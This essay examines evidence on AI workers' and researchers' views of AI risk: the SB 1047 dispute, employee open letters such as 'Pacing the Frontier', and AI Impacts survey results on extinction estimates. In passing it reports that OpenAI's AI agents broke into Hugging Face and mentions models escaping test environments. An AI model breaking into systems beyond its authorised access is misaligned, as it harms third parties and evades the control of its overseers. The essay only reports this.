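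Thirty-seven of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta), according to Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard. They were publicly contradicting their employers about a law that would bind those companies. Until a public outcry earlier that year, OpenAI had made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their shares. Some signers stayed anonymous, which protected them but meant readers couldn't check their signatures.

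Later that month, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures urged Newsom to sign. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* lists Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Mark Ruffalo, Shonda Rhimes, J.J. Abrams and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the superintelligence statement a year later. They deferred to "leading engineers, academics and policymakers" on the danger itself, but put political pressure on the governor by reminding him, "We voted for you." Newsom had just signed separate bills protecting actors from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. SB 1047 did nothing more for actors' jobs, so self-interest alone doesn't explain their support.

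The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill, as did the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Other supporters were the National Organization for Women, the parents' group Parents Together, and a few startups that develop or use AI, including Notion and Imbue. Musk, whose company would probably have had to comply, also spoke in favour.

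### Companies and investors against the bill

OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to set the rules. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was mostly fair, since Kwon mentioned the safety plans and a proposed state board but objected to California enforcing such rules, not to what they would require of OpenAI. The argument for federal rules also depended on Congress passing some, and Wiener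 said it had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", except the TikTok ban.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta said it would deter companies from releasing open models. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Wiener replied that critics of California's 2018 privacy law had also predicted, wrongly, that companies would leave the state.

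The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which manages funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed case against the bill. It argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states, and that existing law already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. It also said that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because even young ones routinely spent that much on training. As evidence, it said that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funding. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but it was counting the computing used for their entire training, while the bill applied that figure to the fine-tuning of a model it already covered.

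Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about future models. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a fixed threshold would soon cover many more models. R Street Institute's earlier *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* raised the opposite problem, that models might escape the rules entirely as computing gets cheaper. One company might train a model just above the cost threshold, and six months later a rival might train a similar one for less than the threshold. Both problems come from using training cost and computing power to judge how dangerous a model is, which Newsom also objected to.

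Wiener's amendments answered some of the other objections. The early bill made developers certify certain facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz feared that executives would have to guess which remote risks to list and could face prosecution for leaving one out. The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", although Wiener said only someone who lied would be guilty. He then removed the perjury provision. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page of arguments and opponents from the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, describes the version with that provision, so its critique doesn't fully apply to the bill Newsom vetoed.

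Other opponents had read the amendments and still wanted a veto. In a joint letter to Newsom, NetChoice (2024) and seven other trade and policy groups accepted that Wiener had made the changes in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, which is a weak objection to a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe. They had a better objection to the wording. The bill calculated training costs from "average market prices" for cloud computing, which are hard to know because large customers negotiate private discounts. The final text let developers make a reasonable estimate, which partly solved the problem.

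The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. Two other industry associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), said it would weaken national security.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic was the only leading AI company to move towards supporting the bill. In July it offered its support if Wiener made amendments, which included removing the planned new agency. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this".

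Amodei particularly liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it. Several companies had published such plans voluntarily, but nothing stopped them from misleading the public about whether they followed the plans. He also thought that linking liability to the quality of the plan would encourage effective precautions. But he worried that the state might give auditors overly rigid rules, that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, that the deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that employees could abuse the whistleblower protections.

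Tech.co reported that Anthropic had given the bill its "support". The sponsors wrote more carefully that Anthropic considered the bill good on balance. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign it. Wiener had also amended the bill substantially towards Anthropic's position, so the company's change of position doesn't show that it had come to favor the original bill.

### Open models, academics and Congress

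Many opponents were most concerned about open models, which startups and university researchers rely on. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify the model. The final bill did not require developers to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but their duty to take reasonable care extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many modified ones. A company that published a model carelessly could therefore have been held responsible for what others did with it.

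The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, called the bill's requirements technically infeasible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* and said the bill would make the most advanced AI less accessible. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The academics who supported the bill also worked with open models. They accepted that liability might stop companies from releasing some of these models, and thought this was right where the risk was unreasonable, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

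Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed the bill. A group of faculty, postdocs and graduate students from several University of California campuses opposed it too, according to the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024).

Eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives, all from California, wrote to Newsom on 15 August to ask for a veto, a step they admitted was unusual. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control everything their users do. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Four days after the letter, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), responded to the amended text. They argued that tests and standards for dangerous capabilities were too undeveloped to base a law on, and that it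 would be better to control the physical materials needed for weapons. They also argued that if California restricted an open model, a developer could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They did praise the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting requirements.

Amodei and the academics agreed with Lofgren and Eshoo that the science of AI safety was immature. Amodei wanted adaptable rules that required a safety process without dictating its content. The academics thought a duty of "reasonable care" would become more demanding as knowledge improved. Lofgren and Eshoo, however, wanted better evidence before the state imposed any such law.

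### What the lists of names establish

Supporters and opponents came from the same professions:

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Li, Stoica |
| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Startups | Imbue, Magic.dev, Notion | Over 130 founders, with Y Combinator |
| California politicians | Wiener, majorities in both houses | Newsom, Pelosi, eight House members |

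Thirty-seven employees of three large companies supported the bill against their employers' position, but they were a tiny fraction of the companies' staff. Colleagues who opposed the bill had little reason to write a letter, because their company had already written one. People in Hollywood who took a public position seem to have been more united.

The lists show that both AI researchers and the industry were divided over the bill. Like the open letters, they can't show which side had more support within a profession. The academics' letter shows how unrepresentative such a list can be. Of its 81 signers, 44 were postdocs or PhD students and some of the others were law professors, so fewer than half were senior AI researchers. Twenty-eight gave an affiliation with Berkeley, where Russell teaches, so the letter may have spread through his colleagues and their students. None of this weakens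 the signers' arguments.

Adding up the lists would count some people twice. Hinton, for example, signed both the academics' letter and, as a former Google researcher, the employees' letter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its co-sponsors claimed a coalition that included "the California legislature", although some legislators voted no, and "77% of California voters", a poll result that depends on how the pollster described the bill. Many of the opponents listed by Chamber of Progress had objected to provisions that Wiener later removed, and some might have accepted the final version.

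### The later laws

After the 2024 veto, some opponents of SB 1047 supported milder bills. In 2025 state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, which would create a voluntary scheme for testing AI. AI scholars endorsed it in an *Open Letter* published by Fathom, a non-profit that co-sponsored the bill. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* took the letter as a sign that more modest proposals were winning over critics of SB 1047.

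Wiener also introduced a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it includes no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Anthropic, which had said only that SB 1047 was likely to do more good than harm, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote.

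In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but the New York law demanded much less, so supporting it doesn't mean OpenAI would have accepted the earlier bill.

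## What people who work at AI companies say

Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may know of dangers that outsiders don't. They also depend on those companies for their pay, and some have signed agreements that limit what they can disclose. Since 2024 they have published several joint statements, the smallest with 13 signers and the largest with more than a thousand.

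### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They argued that companies knew a lot about these risks but had only weak obligations to tell governments about them.

The signers asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money or shares the critic had already earned. They would set up an anonymous channel to their board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They would let staff raise concerns in public as long as the staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers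 thought ordinary whistleblower law would not protect them, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies. VentureBeat reported that the recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, had added to concern about the company's safety policies. A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee that included many of its own board members.

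Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It asked for protection for critics, which someone could support without wanting any particular rule on testing or liability. Three months later, more than 100 current and former employees backed a specific law, California's SB 1047.

In another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on its use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* explains that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take on the work Anthropic had turned down, so the employees were opposing a deal that could have made their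 own companies money.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do the research needed to build better AI. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools to coordinate a slowdown don't exist yet.

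akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that day, has 1,134 signers. Of these, 267 (24%) were anonymous, compared with 46% in the 2024 letter, and the other 867 gave their names. Anthropic had the most signers, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Thinking Machines. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signers on 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386.

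No one running an AI company signed the 2024 letter. This time the signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

News reports did not always describe the request accurately. The signers had asked only for the means to slow AI development, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that they had urged the government to slow it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly wrote in Fortune that the tools were for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary".

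The 70 comments that signers had left by the end of the first day show that people with very different views endorsed this wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague David Clyde feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly prepared attempt at pacing "could do more harm than good". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what governments might do with the technology. Lauren Deason of Meta said someone would first have to clarify what pacing the frontier meant.

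All of the signatories agreed that governments should prepare, but their signatures don't show how many of them would support an actual slowdown, or what they think should trigger one.

Some people outside the companies thought the signers had said too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models escaping their test environments or the end of humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but he thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures it brought.

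### What fraction of each company signed

Unlike most open letters, this one drew on workforces whose size is roughly known. The researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees shown on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
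| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn relies on people to keep their profiles up to date, and its figure for Anthropic looks too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to the registration filing for its stock market listing. The 533 launch-day signers would be 10.1% of that total. The company was growing quickly and probably had fewer employees in July, so the true share was probably a little higher.

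The Google figure is less reliable because the signers include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, while the headcount of 10,219 is far too low for all of Google and probably covers little more than DeepMind. The share for Google as a whole must therefore be well below 1.9%. Trask gave no figure for Meta, where 62 signers would also be a tiny fraction of the staff.

Many employees of AI companies don't build AI. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, technical staff made up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, or about 2,970 of 5,300 people. If all 533 signers were technical staff, they would be 18% of that group. The real share is lower, because a recruiter and several salespeople also signed.

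These percentages are a minimum for support. At least a tenth of Anthropic's employees endorsed the statement, but the rest may have agreed with it, disagreed with it or never seen it. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that much more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. If so, the absence of a junior engineer's signature is little evidence of what they think. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may reflect how the letter spread through each company as well as any difference in opinion.

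### When the employer agrees

Anthropic publicly supported the petition on the day it appeared. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to slow AI progress, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

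OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter on SB 1047 contradicted their company, while Anthropic employees who signed the July 2026 appeal to the US government agreed with their chief executive and with a position the company had already published. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had said in June it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. Signing carried little risk for Anthropic's staff and might have pleased a manager, while colleagues who disagreed had more reason to keep quiet.

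Anthropic's 533 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what its employees independently believe than such a large number would normally be. The signatures from Google and Meta employees, though fewer, deserve more weight because neither company backed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

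The companies' support also matters because Anthropic and OpenAI can lobby for the tools and help build them, which employees can't do just by signing. But neither company promised to slow down, and a slowdown that also bound their rivals would put them at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

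Mowshowitz found only one leading American developer conspicuously missing from the list, Elon Musk's xAI. Agreement on pacing didn't extend to other policies. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign a letter in favour of open models that AI companies published that month.

Employees who opposed "Pacing the Frontier" are hard to count because they had no list to sign. Those who thought their company was doing too little are sometimes easier to identify, because they resign. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, was on the launch-day list of signatories but left in September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that another employee, Jon Benton, had quit shortly before him and accused AI companies of spending too little on safety.

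### Shares, secrecy and who takes the job

Employees who own shares lose money if new rules make their company less valuable. Shares and similar awards made up nearly two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on its staff in a recent quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, held shares worth more than $1 million after Anthropic went public in November 2026. The estimate is reported in *Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on CNN. Hill.com's founder, Andrew Benson, said most people stayed at Anthropic because they understood what leaving would cost them.

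Owning shares does not necessarily keep employees from speaking out. A rule that applies to every company may do little harm to any one of them, and a large company could even benefit from regulatory capture. Wealth can also make employees freer to speak once they can sell their shares. Anthropic let ordinary employees sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, whereas most companies make staff wait three to six months.

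Confidentiality agreements affect what employees can say as well as whether they speak. An employee can report being frightened by the pace of progress, but usually can't publish the internal test result behind the fear. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust the employee's judgement. The signers of the 2024 letter wanted to change this when they asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information as a last resort.

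Staff views also reflect who chooses to work at each company. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so people who share that concern are more likely to apply there, which could help explain why its staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. But people who think the whole industry is reckless may refuse to join any AI company, and some employees who come to think so leave. The views of current staff are therefore not a reliable guide to those of AI researchers in general.

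### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviewers can offer anonymity and approach people who would never sign a petition. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could help build their successors, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

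Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many feared that it would make every other danger arrive faster, or that institutions would not adapt in time. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. People at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios, while one PhD student said that academics who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Social pressure could be affecting opinion in both groups. Company researchers attributed their confidence to watching the technology improve from the inside, but some participants pointed out that believers tend to join these companies and that the companies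 need to impress investors.

The researchers agreed about the danger but were split on "red lines", which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a company crosses them. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to catch. One company researcher thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and another argued that limits set now could block progress that turned out to be harmless.

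Transparency was more popular than fixed limits. According to the study's summary, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. In the detailed results, only five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. These findings can both be true, since someone can support both kinds of rule.

The 20 out of 25 participants who shared this concern don't show that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. Among everyone invited, the share with the concern could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 had it, to 97%, if all of them did. The people invited were not chosen at random either. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten from personal recommendations or contacts made through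 a training programme for AI safety researchers. One author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

A company could get a much better estimate of its employees' views by asking all of them. Anthropic already surveys its staff on other subjects. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports on how AI had changed their work, and about a third of the machine learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of it. The study did not cover which AI laws employees wanted. A company that did ask would need to convince staff that nobody could trace their answers, which would probably be easier for an outside pollster.

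## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time it tried to contact everyone who had recently published at the main AI conferences, whatever their views. Organisers of open letters, by contrast, hear from people who agree with them, and interviewers often rely on their own contacts. The AI Impacts surveys are the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, although the questions behind those figures cover more than extinction.

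### How AI Impacts runs its survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of people who had published in the previous year at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team wrote to every author whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a reported response rate of 15%. For the earlier waves, the team invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and got 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

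People who worry about AI might be more willing than others to answer a survey about its dangers, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each, which gave people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to answer. Grace describes these steps in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. The team had also tested the questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant.

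Answering every question would take too long, so most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, who should resemble the rest. The team also runs split-sample experiments, randomly assigning different wordings of a question to different groups so that any large difference between their answers can be attributed to the wording.

Almost all respondents to the 2023 survey answered two questions that mentioned extinction. The first asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will one day exist. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question, near the end of the survey, asked directly for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment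 of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three wordings of this question.

### The extinction questions side by side

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9.0% | 2,704 |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
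| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot, while low answers can't lower it much because none can be below 0%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same figures as in the second row of the table. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are, so a campaigner who wants a frightening number will prefer it.

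Respondents gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher median probability than extinction from AI advances in general, and a mean 3.2 points higher. These answers are hard to reconcile, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The difference in means has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same thing happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for losing control and 15.7% for AI advances in general, with about 150 people answering each version. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

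The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference in researchers' answers. It took a shift of at most about ten percentage points in the share who gave a probability of at least 10%. That share was 51.4% on the control wording, just enough to make the median 10%. It was below half on the other two direct wordings, and 41.2% on one of them.

With a 100-year limit, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

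The largest gap is between the first row of the table, with a mean of 9.0%, and the other rows, with means between 14% and 19%, even though nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. The first figure should be the higher one, because an "extremely bad" outcome is at least as likely as extinction and the question also assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have held down the highest answers because they had to leave room for the good outcomes. Grace and colleagues correctly emphasise that the medians were mostly consistent, but anyone who quotes a mean should say which question it came from.

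Wording affected the answers much more when the team asked about dates. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why two such similar questions produced answers 69 years apart.

### The latest wave

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. After the team removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

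On the general wording about AI advances, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three direct wordings, which 1,489 people answered, the 2024 mean was 18.2%, less than two points above the 2023 mean of about 16.6%, pooled the same way. In the pooled 2024 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%, so the median again only narrowly reached 10%. The response rate was lower than in 2023, so some of the change could also reflect who chose to reply.

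Earlier waves don't show a steady rise in concern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, reports a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, the same as in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the mean answer to that question fell from 14% to 9.0%, while the mean on the direct question about AI advances barely changed.

Respondents to the latest wave answered before any of the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio notes that their answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The figures are the newest in this series, but they can't show how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

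People who quote the results often leave out half of the question. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), by the broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Respondents had estimated the chance of extinction or of permanent and severe disempowerment, and a person could survive the second. They gave one number for both outcomes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 10% applies to each.

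### Researchers who did not reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Most invited researchers did not respond, so non-response bias could have made the profession look more worried than it is.

Grace does not consider a 15% response rate low for such a large survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This comparison shows that the team recruited competently, but it doesn't reduce the possible bias, because the views of the other 85% of invited researchers are still unknown.

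Grace's evidence about people who quit partway through is more persuasive. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct extinction question had been among the least concerned.

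The team also looked up demographic details for a large number of people who had not replied and compared them with the respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. They expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a perfectly balanced sample would have shown slightly more concern. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues concluded that most groups had responded at similar rates.

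These comparisons rule out some sources of bias, but the team could only look up facts such as gender and education. Researchers who match on those facts can still disagree completely about extinction risk, and those on one side may be much more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI.

### The organisers and the value of a quick guess

AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, which tries to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some researchers may have recognised Grace's name on the invitation. She accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part and that a few critics deliberately stayed away. But she found that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. She also expected American-educated and industry researchers to know the organisers better than others, yet the median was at least 5% in every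 such group she checked.

Grace rejects the suspicion that the team wanted to please its funders, saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the team's funding went to paying respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some. Her argument about motive is reasonable, but the published questions are better protection because anyone can check them for slanted wording.

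Grace's strongest reply uses a question that asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest of theirs. Grace then looked only at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" (illustrated in the survey as "I can't remember thinking about this"). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so committed activists can't be responsible for the headline figure.

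The same result supports a different criticism, that some of the estimates come from people with no considered view. If someone who can't remember thinking about a subject gives 5%, they may mean only "unlikely but possible". Some respondents may have meant a far smaller chance, which is a problem in any survey that asks for small probabilities. About 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

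Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, but argues that they still disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey can support that claim even if it can't support a precise percentage. In 2023, about 1,000 researchers who had published at leading venues put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, and the views of those who didn't reply wouldn't change that. Grace also points out that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to leave a technology alone depends on a guess about its dangers too.

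### Who counts as an expert

Publishing at one of six venues is a clear criterion for who counts as an AI researcher, and outsiders can check it. But it includes people who study narrow technical problems and have never considered where AI is heading, and it excludes people who build the most capable systems without publishing. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest wave because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing how to do AI research is different from knowing how to forecast its effects on society.

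Even when the field was much smaller, there was no agreed definition of the right experts to survey. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four separate groups in 2012 and 2013 to find out what "the best experts" thought.

Who is surveyed can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The median in AI Impacts' latest wave, which set no deadline, was 10%. A deadline should lower an estimate, so the wording doesn't explain why the safety leaders' figure was so much higher. The 14 months between the surveys might account for some of the gap.

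The gap between safety leaders' and conference authors' estimates of the danger probably comes mostly from who was asked. People who believe AI could well end humanity have a good reason to make a career of preventing it, while those who find the idea silly will work on something else. Safety leaders have thought harder about the question than most conference authors, but high estimates are to be expected from people who chose their field because they thought the danger was large. AI researchers aren't neutral either, since few people would spend their careers on a technology they expected to be disastrous.

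Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded video interviews with a still narrower group, current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The organisers had approached people through their own contacts and acknowledged that their sample was unrepresentative, with too many members of safety teams.

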